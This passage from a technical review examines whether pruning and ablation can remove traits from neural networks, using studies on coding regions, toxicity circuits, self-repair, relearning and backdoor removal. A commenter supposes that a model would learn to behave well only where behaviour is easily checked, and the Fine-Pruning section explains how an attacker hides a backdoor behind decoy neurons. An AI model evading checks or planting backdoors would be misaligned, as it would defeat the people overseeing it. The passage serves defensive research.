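where *L* is the loss on a text and the domains are subdivisions of the dataset. The product estimates what zeroing the weight would do. The gradient is the slope of the loss, and a weight of size *w* has to move a distance *w* to reach zero, so slope times distance gives the approximate change in the loss. For example, zeroing a weight of 0.4 with a gradient of 0.05 should change the loss by about 0.02. For a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 0.5, the estimate is only 0.005, because the slope is steep but the weight is already near zero.

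This estimate assumes that the slope stays constant as a weight goes to zero and that every other weight stays the same. Neither assumption is safe when a program zeroes millions of weights at once, so researchers can use the score only to pick candidates, which they then have to zero to see the actual effect.

Kum and colleagues calculated the score once on code in ten programming languages and once on Wikipedia articles in six human languages. They then defined a capability region, the set of weights that matter for code but not for general text, by subtracting one list from the other:

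region = (top k% of weights for code) minus (top k% of weights for general text)

With *k* at 0.5%, the region in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contains about 24 million weights, or roughly 0.3% of the model.

The subtraction is necessary because some weights matter for everything. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) used a related score that combines weights and gradients to find a tiny set of weights whose removal severely degrades a whole model. Ranking weights by their importance for code alone could easily select weights like these, and removing them would damage the whole model rather than just its ability to code.

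Even with the subtraction, zeroing any 24 million weights might harm coding. Kum and colleagues therefore built a magnitude-matched control for each region. The control contains the same number of weights from each of the model's weight matrices, with the same distribution of sizes, but none of the region's own weights. If zeroing the region does much more damage than zeroing the control, the number and size of the weights can't explain the difference.

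They measured the models' perplexity and tested them on HumanEval (164 Python programming problems), GSM8K (school mathematics word problems) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage). HumanEval tests a language that they had kept out of the code used for the search. These are the results at the 0.5% threshold.

| Model | Weights zeroed | HumanEval | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
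|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 8.29 |
| | Region | 0.0 | 18.0 | 68.4 | 15.25 |
| | Control | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 9.43 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | 38.4 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 6.26 |
| | Region | 0.0 | 32.0 | 80.8 | 7.84 |
| | Control | 32.3 | 39.0 | 80.4 | 6.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 48.8 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 13.28 |
| | Region | 0.0 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 21.47 |
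| | Control | 47.0 | 63.5 | 66.6 | 14.94 |

All three models lost the ability to solve any HumanEval problem, while the controls reduced that ability only slightly. This removal was far more complete than what Pochinkov and Schoots achieved with neurons, though the two studies used different models and tests. The weights can be scattered through the network in any pattern, which fits the earlier finding that functions need not match groups of neurons.

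Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 63.5 points on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, when Kum and colleagues zeroed the region, but only 7 when they zeroed the control, so most of the loss came from the particular weights they chose. They had compared code only with encyclopaedia articles, which contain little step-by-step calculation, so the subtraction could not spare weights that programming and arithmetic share. Kum and colleagues describe the region as "code-biased rather than code-exclusive". Adding mathematics to the retain set might protect performance on GSM8K, but it would also leave in place any coding ability that depends on the shared weights.

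The amount of sharing seems to vary between models. Mistral lost 22 points on GSM8K with the region zeroed and 15 with the control zeroed. The smaller Llama model lost 13 and 5. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

General damage of the kind perplexity measures cannot explain the whole loss of coding ability. At the 0.1% threshold, the large Llama model had a perplexity of 15.48 and still scored 28.7 on HumanEval. At 0.5%, its perplexity was slightly lower, but it scored zero. General damage may also explain part of the loss, since zeroing the region raises perplexity more than the control does, and HumanEval may be a fragile test. A program has to be correct from beginning to end to pass, whereas a damaged model can still pick the right answer from a short list.

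Engineers could also prune less of the model. At the 0.25% threshold, the same model scored 3.7 on HumanEval and 47.5 on GSM8K, so it kept a little coding ability and much more arithmetic. But no threshold removed nearly all of its coding ability while preserving nearly all of its mathematical ability, as one would have if coding had its own module.

### Compressed and adapted copies of a model

Companies usually change a model's weights between training and deployment. They may store the weights with less numerical precision (quantisation), prune the least important ones to save computation, or adapt the model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If any of these changes moved an ability to different weights, zeroing the region found in the original model would not remove the ability from the deployed one.

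Kum and colleagues tested this on 21 model pairs, made by applying three kinds of quantisation, three kinds of pruning and one LoRA adaptation to each of the three models. For the quantised and pruned copies, they zeroed the same weights they had found in the original model. For the LoRA models, they used the region found in a version of the same model that had been fine-tuned on the same examples with every weight updated. HumanEval scores fell to zero or nearly zero in almost every case. The smallest drop was in the Mistral model with LoRA, which kept less than a tenth of its earlier score. Copies with the control zeroed kept between 61% and 115% of their earlier scores.

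They then repeated the search on each compressed or adapted copy. The new region typically contained only about 60% of the old one, and in one case 22%. By comparison, when they searched the same unaltered model twice with different samples of text, at least 92% of the region was the same. Yet zeroing either the old or the new region removed nearly all coding ability from almost every copy.

So there is no single list of coding weights to find. When Kum and colleagues zeroed only the weights common to both lists in a pair, this did more damage than zeroing the rest of either list in 20 of the 21 pairs, but it reduced the HumanEval score to zero in only four. Evidently, engineers can disable the same ability by zeroing many different sets of weights. This makes their task easier, because they don't need to find one exact set, but it also means that they may disable the ability while leaving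 many of the weights that supported it untouched.

The adaptation result also does not show whether coding ability would return during the retraining step of module pruning. Kum and colleagues trained the LoRA models from the intact starting model, on 500 general instruction examples, and cut a region only after that training.

### Connections between components

Deleting a polysemantic neuron removes everything it contributes to later parts of the network. Cutting one of its outgoing connections is more precise, because the other later parts still receive its output. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) applied this idea to toxic language in GPT-2 Small, using connections between whole components. They represented the model as a graph with 11,611 connections between 158 points, one for each attention head, each feed-forward block, the input and the output. Each component takes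 in the sum of the earlier outputs, so one can cut a connection by subtracting a single output from one recipient's sum and leaving it in place for the rest.

Instead of scoring the connections separately, Li and colleagues learned which ones to cut. They gave each connection a number *m* between 0 and 1, and the receiving component got

m × (actual output of the sender) + (1 − m) × (replacement value)

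The replacement value was either zero or the sender's mean output. They started with every *m* at 1, which is the intact model, and used gradient descent to minimise

(loss on ordinary text) − α × (loss on toxic text) + λ × (penalty for the number of cuts)

The second term rewards bad predictions of toxic text. The weight λ on the penalty rises during training, so the search first finds cuts that work and then undoes the unnecessary ones. At the end, each *m* becomes either 0 or 1. Because gradient descent adjusts all the cuts together, this search can in principle find two redundant pathways even when removing either one alone would appear to have little effect.

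The toxic examples came from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notoriously offensive. For comparison, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned all the model's weights to predict ordinary text well and toxic text badly. A separate classifier then rated the toxicity of each model's output from 0 to 1.

| Model | Toxicity of output | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
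|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 connections set to zero | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections set to the mean | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

Cutting 12 of the 11,611 connections reduced toxicity noticeably and barely worsened performance on ordinary text. Fine-tuning reduced toxicity much further, but it made the model far worse at predicting ordinary text that followed something toxic. Someone who wanted a model to respond sensibly to an abusive message might prefer cutting connections.

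Li and colleagues defined a behaviour as removed when the model predicts examples of it badly, but the loss on toxic text does not fit this definition well. It had risen by less than 2% after 12 cuts, and after 84 it was lower than in the original model. The altered models wrote less toxic text but could still predict it about as well as before. The cuts seem to have changed what the model tends to produce while leaving its knowledge of toxic language largely in place.

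Li and colleagues preferred to make few cuts because fine-tuning millions of weights on a few examples of a bad behaviour can teach the model to avoid only those examples. A mask with one on-off choice for each of 11,611 connections has less capacity to memorise them. The researchers tested this on a small digit classifier, using 30 examples of the digit 3 and merging the ten digits into five answer categories. Cutting about 400 of the classifier's 38,000 connections reduced accuracy on unseen 3s from nearly perfect to 21%, close to the 20% expected from guessing, while accuracy on other digits fell only from 99% to 97%.

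In GPT-2, though, Li and colleagues made the cuts while the model was running, so the procedure isn't strictly module pruning. A connection between two attention heads doesn't correspond to particular weights that an engineer could set to zero before retraining.

### Low-rank edits

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, gave up on deletion because they think that abilities don't belong to particular components at all. A single neuron or head takes part in several abilities, and a single ability draws on many of them across different layers. They therefore left the original weights in place and added a small learned change to each of the model's weight matrices:

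new W = W + s · B · A

Here *s* is a fixed scale, *A* has two rows and *B* has two columns. The added matrix therefore has rank 2 and can respond to only two directions in its input. Training makes the right and wrong answers to questions about the target ability equally likely, and penalises any effect of the added matrices on general text.

On Llama-3.2-1B, this reduced accuracy by 20 percentage points for translation, 28 for moral reasoning and 43 for identifying who receives something in a sentence. Perplexity, originally 11.1, stayed at 11.1 or 11.2. For comparison, Fu and colleagues added noise to components picked out by eight existing methods. On the sentence task, this raised perplexity to between 20 and 210 and reduced accuracy by less.

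The low side effects support Fu and colleagues' view that component boundaries are a poor guide to where an ability lies. But noise is a crude intervention, so the comparison makes the existing methods look worse than zeroing with a matched control would have. The abilities were also only partly removed, and the training teaches the model to be indifferent between answers, which it could learn without losing any knowledge. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a two-dimensional edit that disables an ability may not be the only or minimal representation of it.

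### Zero or the mean

Ngo proposed setting weights to zero, but zero is not always a neutral value. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 4.9 and 5.1. Later layers have adapted to an input of about 5, so if it drops to 0, they may fail for reasons unrelated to losing the information carried by the small variations. Li and colleagues use this argument to support mean ablation, which removes that information but keeps the activation near its usual level by fixing it at its average.

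Experiments on other networks found the opposite. Morcos and colleagues found that in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting activations to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. Pochinkov and Schoots tried to compensate for deleted attention neurons by adding their average contribution to the next layer's bias, but this did not work well in early tests.

The difference may come from how the activations are distributed. A neuron that is at 0 on 95 inputs out of 100 and at 10 on the other five has a mean of 0.5, a value it never takes. Fixing it there would disturb the 95 inputs on which it normally contributes nothing, so zero is the better replacement. The mean is better for the neuron that stays near 5. The collapse of Llama 2 could be like this second example, if the critical neurons had large activations on most inputs. Li and colleagues also mention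 a third option, replacing the activation with a value sampled at random from its usual range.

In the paper's results, setting 84 connections to the mean reduced toxicity more than setting 12 to zero. This doesn't show which replacement value works better, because the two searches also differed in their settings and number of cuts.

In module pruning, the choice matters most when researchers are deciding what to remove. If zeroing a group of neurons ruins a skill only because it shifts the input to later layers away from its usual level, researchers will mistake the group for a module. The choice matters less after the cut, because retraining can correct a constant shift by adjusting the biases of later neurons, if the network has biases.

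### What a lesion cannot prove

A successful ablation shows that a network needed certain parts to do a task under the conditions of the test, but those parts may not be specialised for the task. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a processor that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip from an early Atari games console, disabled each of its transistors in turn, and checked whether it could still start the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

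Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped the processor running all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Some of the remaining few hundred stopped just one game. Nobody designed the transistors that stopped only *Donkey Kong* for that game, though the usual logic of lesion studies would label them *Donkey Kong* transistors. Each belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two numbers, which that game happened to need in a way the other two did not. Jonas and Kording called the finding "grossly misleading" and thought it unlikely to generalise to other games.

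They objected that lesions do not explain how a system works. An engineer who wants to remove something may not need that explanation if disabling a transistor reliably stops *Donkey Kong* and nothing else of value. But an engineer who has tested only a few games can't be sure of this, because a transistor that looks specific to one of three games might be necessary for a dozen others. Similarly, the coding region looked fairly specific to coding on HellaSwag and much less so on GSM8K. Without GSM8K, a mathematics test, Kum and colleagues would have missed the largest side effect they found.

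Lesions with no observed effect are also hard to interpret. A transistor whose removal doesn't affect three games may be essential for a fourth, or another transistor may do the same job. This case is more worrying for safety, because engineers might wrongly conclude that a group of neurons plays no role in a trait it helps to produce.

Matched controls show whether the choice of parts matters. Running the search in both directions also helps, because if only one of two abilities ever breaks, it may just be the more fragile one. Pochinkov and Schoots did this with code and general text, and could selectively remove either one. Jonas and Kording recommended isolating a single function before looking for the parts responsible, for instance by having the processor repeat one arithmetic operation. Researchers can approximate this with a language model by choosing forget and retain sets that differ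 in only one respect.

### Data that capture the trait

Such pairs of datasets are easy to find for code, and fairly easy for insults, because people can label an insult by reading it. All the methods above depend on data of this kind. Selective pruning and the coding-regions method compare a network's behaviour on two datasets, Circuit Breaking needs examples of bad text to train its mask, and SCALPEL needs questions with right and wrong answers. Pochinkov and Schoots list as a limitation that their method works only when a dataset neatly captures the ability. They add that engineers will often want to remove abilities for which they have no such dataset.

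The examples in a dataset can also share more than the labeled trait. Toxic posts from one message board, for instance, also share vocabulary, style and recurring political topics. A search can't separate the toxicity from these other features unless the retain set contains harmless text that has them. The problem arises even with single facts. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* describes training a model to forget that the capital of France is Paris. The model also forgot that the capital of Italy is Rome, about 75% as strongly, apparently because much of the unlearning affected how the model processes the word "capital".

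The researchers behind that report would most like to remove tendencies such as deceptiveness and power-seeking, which they expect to be harder to separate from general abilities than facts are. A fact comes up in a limited range of sentences, while a tendency can appear in almost any situation, through skills the model also uses for legitimate purposes. Whether a statement is deceptive depends on what information the model has, so two identical sentences could belong in different datasets.

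A commenter on the report doubted that removal would add anything, even if engineers had the data. He argued that if they can recognise bad behaviour well enough to build a forget set, they can penalise it directly in ordinary training. If they can recognise it only in situations that are easy to check, he expected the model to learn to behave well in those situations and badly elsewhere, whichever method they used. One of the researchers replied that later changes to the model are likely to undo behavioural training, and that he would feel safer with the tendency gone from the weights. But he conceded that the model would probably learn to behave well only in the easily checked situations, especially if engineers tried to remove easily checked bad behaviour while reinforcement learning was accidentally rewarding the hidden kind. He was more hopeful about removing the tendency first and doing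 reinforcement learning afterwards.

Even the crude monitoring of activations that Ngo suggested needs such data. Brain scans can locate a skill only if researchers know what the person is doing during the scan. Similarly, to find the neurons that are active during deception, researchers would first need a set of cases in which they could reliably tell that the model was deceiving someone.

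## How the rest of the network compensates and relearns

Zeroing the neurons that produce a trait may not remove it, because the rest of the network can compensate. Some of this compensation, called self-repair, happens within a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output), with no change to the weights. Self-repair mostly makes modules harder to find. Relearning takes longer because it requires further training, and it determines whether a trait stays away once it has gone.

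### Self-repair in a single forward pass

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Since every layer adds its output to the same list of numbers, researchers can calculate a layer's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to a given token's logit. They can also measure the layer's total effect by ablating it, running the later layers on what remains, and seeing how far the logit falls. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation removes the layer's contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

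McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the reverse for most layers and prompts. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They ablated each layer in turn by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other later attention layers hardly changed.

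They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Feed-forward blocks near the end of the model also compensated. In the intact model, these blocks often lower the logit of the leading token, and they lowered it less after an attention layer that promoted the token was removed. Both effects were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

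Ablating a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single attention heads on a large general collection of text. They defined the amount of compensation as

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the model have restored 60% of what the head contributed.

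Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, but its size varied too much for them to give a simple rule. For the same head, later parts might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the whole loss on another, in which case the model predicted the token better without the head. Testing a cut on a small set of prompts can therefore mislead, because later parts that compensate little on those prompts may compensate much more on others.

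### Where the compensation comes from

Researchers who had earlier seen backup heads in GPT-2 Small suspected that dropout caused them, because it would train a network to work with parts missing. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because the Chinchilla model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues suggested that gradient descent might occasionally break a component during training, which would also favour networks that can work without that component. They called this conjecture and mentioned superposition as another possible cause.

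Rushing and Nanda traced part of the effect to arithmetic that has nothing to do with backups. Before a model calculates its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the final list of numbers by a scale *S*, which is proportional to the list's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the list smaller. If the new scale is *S′*, then with no other compensation

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

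For example, if the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. It falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5 only because everything that remains has grown by 2%. By a rough estimate, this rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Zero ablation can change the scale especially strongly. For one head in a small Pythia model, zeroing the output reduced the scale on every token examined, while substituting an output from other text reduced it on about 91% of tokens.

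Individual neurons in the late feed-forward blocks also caused some of the change. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation on a given token, but the neurons varied between prompts. For one head in the small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens with the most self-repair.

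A broader explanation, which Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, is that many layers make small corrections to the same running prediction. If one head fails to make a correction, a later head can still make it. Some of their evidence comes from a task in which GPT-2 Small has to work out who receives something in a sentence. Some heads copy the right name to the output, and later heads start copying it when researchers ablate the first ones. When Rushing and Nanda gave the later heads the input that the earlier ones normally receive, the later heads copied the name even without an ablation. But heads that do very basic jobs, such as looking up the previous token, did not seem to have backups, so the hypothesis probably covers only part of what a model does.

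Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation after all. In their view, the parts that seem to step in were already at work in the intact model, pushing against the part that researchers later remove. They tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to say whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal behind the answer. The researchers varied this signal in steps instead of deleting it, and measured how much other neurons and directions in later layers contributed to the right answer:

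contribution = baseline + slope × dose

A dose of 1 leaves the model intact, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. Suppose a neuron has a baseline of 0.5 and a slope of −2. It contributes −1.5 at a dose of 1 and 0.5 at a dose of 0, so it seems to compensate for the missing signal, although its response to that signal has not changed. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The straight lines also predicted the results fairly well at intermediate doses that the researchers had not used to fit them.

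If this holds more widely, engineers could look for likely compensators before they cut anything. The slopes were generally steeper for neurons whose incoming weights lined up with the outgoing weights of the core neurons, and engineers can check that alignment without running the model. But the researchers chose the 81 candidates for their links to words about truth and falsehood, and most of the evidence comes from one task. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, far less than Rushing and Nanda had found, possibly because shifting one or two neurons changes the overall size of the activations less than removing a head does.

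Their dose scale also shows why zeroing a neuron can have odd effects. For a pair of matching true and false statements, the dose is

dose = 2 × (midpoint − imposed value) / (value on the other statement − value on this one)

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 3. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of 2 × 3 / (2 − 4) = −3 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and triples its size. On the false statement the dose is +3, which triples the signal. Zeroing this neuron was meant to remove the information, but it pushes every answer towards "false", and later neurons respond to the push.

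### Why testing one part at a time misses modules

A head and its backup are redundant, so ablating one part at a time can make both look unimportant. Testing combinations of heads would reveal their importance but quickly becomes impractical. A 32-layer model with 32 heads in each layer has 1,024 single heads to test, but 523,776 pairs and more than 178 million triples.

Even in a very small network, removing neurons one at a time can fail to reveal their function. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed pairs of neurons from a digit classifier with 20 neurons in its first hidden layer. For one pair, the classifier still recognized some images of the digit 6 when either neuron was missing alone, but it misclassified more than half of those images when both were missing.

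Importance scores that use gradients can fail for a similar reason. An attention head's weights on the tokens it reads sum to one. If a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two tokens that carry the same information, and researchers remove one, the weight on the other rises to 1 and the head's output stays the same. Slightly lowering one token's attention score also shifts weight to the other without changing the output, so the gradient makes both attention scores look unimportant. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) documents self-repair between attention scores in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters, and changes the gradient calculation so that the affected scores receive more credit.

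Rushing and Nanda were less worried about searches that only have to separate important parts from unimportant ones. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so a head may still stand out even if it loses a large fraction of its measured effect. They expected mistakes mainly with borderline parts, or on narrow tasks where the compensation is complete. But McGrath and colleagues, who discovered the Hydra effect while working on automated ablation searches, warned that the more important a component is, the more likely the network is to withstand its removal.

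One remedy is to look for backups after removing the parts already found. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, rank each remaining part by

growth = (damage from ablating it after the first set has gone) − (damage from ablating it in the intact model)

If removing a head lowers performance by 0.1 when everything else is present and by 1.5 after the first cut, its effect has grown by 1.4 and it is probably a backup. In a task about who receives something, freezing the heads identified this way prevented much of the compensation. Adding them to the known circuit reduced its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24. Ranking heads by this growth also gave better additions than matched random choices in all eight models tested outside the GPT-2 family.

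Selective pruning uses a similar idea when it recalculates every neuron's score after each cut. Both approaches have to find some parts to remove before they can look for backups, so neither can start if a trait has several equally strong routes and the search finds none of them. A learned mask like the one in *Circuit Breaking* avoids this problem in principle, though gradient descent on the mask can still miss a combination of parts.

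### What gradient descent does to zeroed weights

Retraining changes the weights, so it might undo the cut itself. The following derivation is original and needs only the chain rule of calculus. Take a neuron with inputs *x*, incoming weights *w*, bias *b* and outgoing weights *v*:

z = w · x + b

a = s(z), with s(0) = 0

The neuron adds *a* · *v* to the numbers that the next layer reads. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers, or in other words how the loss would change if each of them rose slightly. For a single training example, the gradients on the neuron's own weights are

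∂L/∂v = a · g

∂L/∂w = (v · g) · s′(z) · x

∂L/∂b = (v · g) · s′(z)

If *w*, *b* and *v* are all zero, then *a* and *v* · *g* are zero on every training example. The gradients of all three parameters are therefore zero, and training cannot restore the neuron, whatever data is used. Zeroing a different set of parameters has different results. Two common activation functions are ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, and GELU, a smoother version.

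| Weights set to zero | Gradient on outgoing weights | Gradient on incoming weights and bias | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming, bias and outgoing | Zero | Zero | The neuron stays dead |
| Outgoing only | Usually not zero | Zero at first | The outgoing weights regrow, then the others change |
| Incoming and bias only | Zero at first | Zero with ReLU, usually not zero with GELU | The neuron stays dead with ReLU but can regrow with GELU |
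| One incoming weight of a working neuron | Usually not zero | Usually not zero | The missing weight can regrow |

Zeroing only a neuron's outgoing weights is the riskiest choice for removing a trait. The neuron still detects whatever it used to detect, and retraining only has to reconnect it. Suppose its activation is 2, the gradient on one of the numbers it used to affect is −0.3, and the step size is 0.1. One step moves the outgoing weight from 0 to −0.1 × 2 × (−0.3) = 0.06. Zeroing a capability region made of scattered single weights has the same weakness, because most of the neurons involved still work.

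Engineers can prevent regrowth by multiplying each weight by a fixed mask *m* after every step, where *m* is 0 for a pruned weight and 1 for any other:

w ← m · (w − η · ∂L/∂w)

A mask is sensible even for a neuron whose weights are all zero, because many optimizers move each weight according to a running average of past gradients. If engineers prune a network during training and keep the old averages, the neuron's weights can move on the next step even though their current gradients are zero.

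The mask protects only the place where the trait used to be. Whether other neurons take over depends on the loss. Let *a* and *v* be the removed neuron's old activation and outgoing weights. If the network recovered a small fraction ε of what that neuron contributed, the loss on the retraining data would change by about

ε × average of (g · v)a

where *g* comes from the pruned network. If this average is negative, recovering part of the old contribution lowers the loss, and gradient descent tends to move surviving weights in that direction if they can produce something similar. If it is zero or positive, this first pressure to rebuild the function is absent. The estimate covers only small changes and can shift as training continues. The surviving neurons may also produce the same behaviour by a different computation, which the formula would miss.

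### Recovering useful performance

Ngo's plan needs retraining to repair the damage to wanted tasks, and there is fairly strong evidence that retraining can do this in image networks. Meyes and colleagues took VGG-19, a standard network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and zeroed a quarter of the filters in one of the two layers that mattered most for its accuracy. (A filter plays much the same role as a neuron.) They then froze the earlier layers and retrained the later ones on the original training data.

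After one pass through the 1.2 million training images, all five damaged copies were within one percentage point of their original accuracy, although some had lost far more accuracy than others. Accuracy here is the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses. The researchers then repeated the cycle of cutting and retraining on another copy until about 80% of the filters in one layer were gone, and it still came within four points of its original accuracy. Most of the improvement came in the first pass of each cycle.

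This suggests that retraining a pruned network can take little compute, since one pass through the data is a small part of the original training. But the researchers removed filters without regard to any unwanted trait and retrained on data that covered everything the network had learned. The experiment therefore shows that a damaged network can recover a great deal, and the same kind of recovery could bring back a trait that engineers meant to remove.

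Retraining might also restore skills that pruning damaged by accident, such as the mathematical ability that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost when its coding weights were zeroed. But if programming relies on the same calculations, training the pruned model on mathematics could also rebuild some of its coding ability.

### Place names return in two epochs

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tracked a removed concept through retraining. They first fine-tuned small language models to find and label names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked every neuron by how much its average activation on place names differed from its average on other words, zeroed the top half, and fine-tuned the model again on the same labelled text.

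The results for DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, look dramatic. F1 combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct, and its maximum is 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the others is from a single run.

| What Lo and colleagues pruned and measured | Before pruning | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
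|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place-name neurons; all kinds of name | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| Place-name neurons; places only | 0.959 | 0.049 | 0.941 | 0.955 |
| Person-name neurons; people only | 0.965 | 0.020 | 0.947 | 0.949 |

The ability also seemed to move. Before pruning, the last layer of DistilBERT held 22% of the neurons that responded most to place names, more than any other layer. After pruning and retraining, it held 9%, and the largest share, 20%, was in layer 4 of 6. One neuron that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese", and later recovered its response to "Bronze". Neurons that took on the removed concept had often responded to something similar before, though Lo and colleagues caution that they have not established a precise relationship. An engineer who checked only the old location could miss the concept's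 return. The neurons that took on the concept also had other roles, so pruning them would do more damage to the network's other abilities.

Lo and colleagues rank each neuron relative to the others in the same model, so these shares show where the concept was strongest but not how much of it there was. They also removed half of the neurons, far more than a specific module for place names would need. The model could no longer label names of any kind, so the cut removed a whole skill and perhaps much else. In DistilGPT2, a second small model, pruning the place-name neurons reduced F1 less (from 0.434 to 0.385) than pruning the same number at random (from 0.443 to 0.219), which is the opposite of what one would expect if the ranking had found neurons essential to the task.

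The retraining data matter more for Ngo's proposal. DistilBERT's retraining text contained thousands of labelled place names, and the loss penalised the model each time it missed one. The result shows that a pruned network can quickly relearn an ability that training rewards, even after losing half of its neurons. It doesn't show whether the model would have relearned to recognise place names if the researchers had left them out of the data.

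### Backdoors mostly stay away

In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tested a procedure close to the one Ngo proposed three years later. They were trying to remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a network and that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The retraining data did not reward these behaviours. They reproduced three attacks from earlier work. In one, a face-recognition network identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as a person of the attacker's choice. In the others, a noise pattern made a speech network mistake one spoken digit for the next, and a sticky note made a traffic-sign network misread the sign.

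The defender doesn't know the trigger and has only clean inputs. Liu and colleagues therefore pruned neurons that were almost inactive on clean data, on the theory that the backdoor uses spare capacity. They started with the least active neurons in the last convolutional layer, stopped when accuracy on clean inputs began to fall, and then fine-tuned the network on clean data. This method needs no forget set, unlike the searches for coding or toxicity.

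They also designed an attack that anticipates the pruning. The attacker prunes the inactive neurons, trains the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then restores the inactive ones as decoys. A defender who prunes the least active neurons removes the decoys and leaves the backdoor in neurons that the network needs for its ordinary work. The table gives the attack's success rate under each defence.

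| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attack | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, attack with decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary attack | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, attack with decoys | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary attack | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, attack with decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

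Pruning followed by fine-tuning never reduced accuracy on clean inputs by more than 0.2 percentage points, and it raised accuracy on traffic signs. Fine-tuning alone often failed against the ordinary attack because training on clean data doesn't change a backdoor neuron whose activation is zero on every clean input. In these ReLU networks, the gradients on such a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are also zero. Pruning removes these neurons. When the backdoor uses neurons that are also active on clean inputs, pruning misses it, but fine-tuning changes the weights it uses.

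These are the best results here for Ngo's combination of cutting and retraining. They depend on the backdoor being useless on clean inputs, so no training example rewards the network for keeping or rebuilding it. The traffic-sign backdoor was only partly removed, although that attack is easier to achieve because any misreading of a sign with a sticky note counts as a success. The networks were small image and speech classifiers, and Liu and colleagues said they could not guarantee that a cleverer attacker would fail. Such an attacker might find starting weights from which clean fine-tuning leads to a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor.

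### Telling relearning from uncovering

When a removed ability returns after a little training, the model may have relearned it, or the ability may have been in the weights all along. This difference is important for judging a removal method. A common test is to fine-tune the edited model on the removed ability for a small, fixed amount of training, then measure how well it performs, which is called its elicited performance. Fast recovery suggests that the ability was still there, but it's hard to set a threshold because a capable model can also learn new material quickly.

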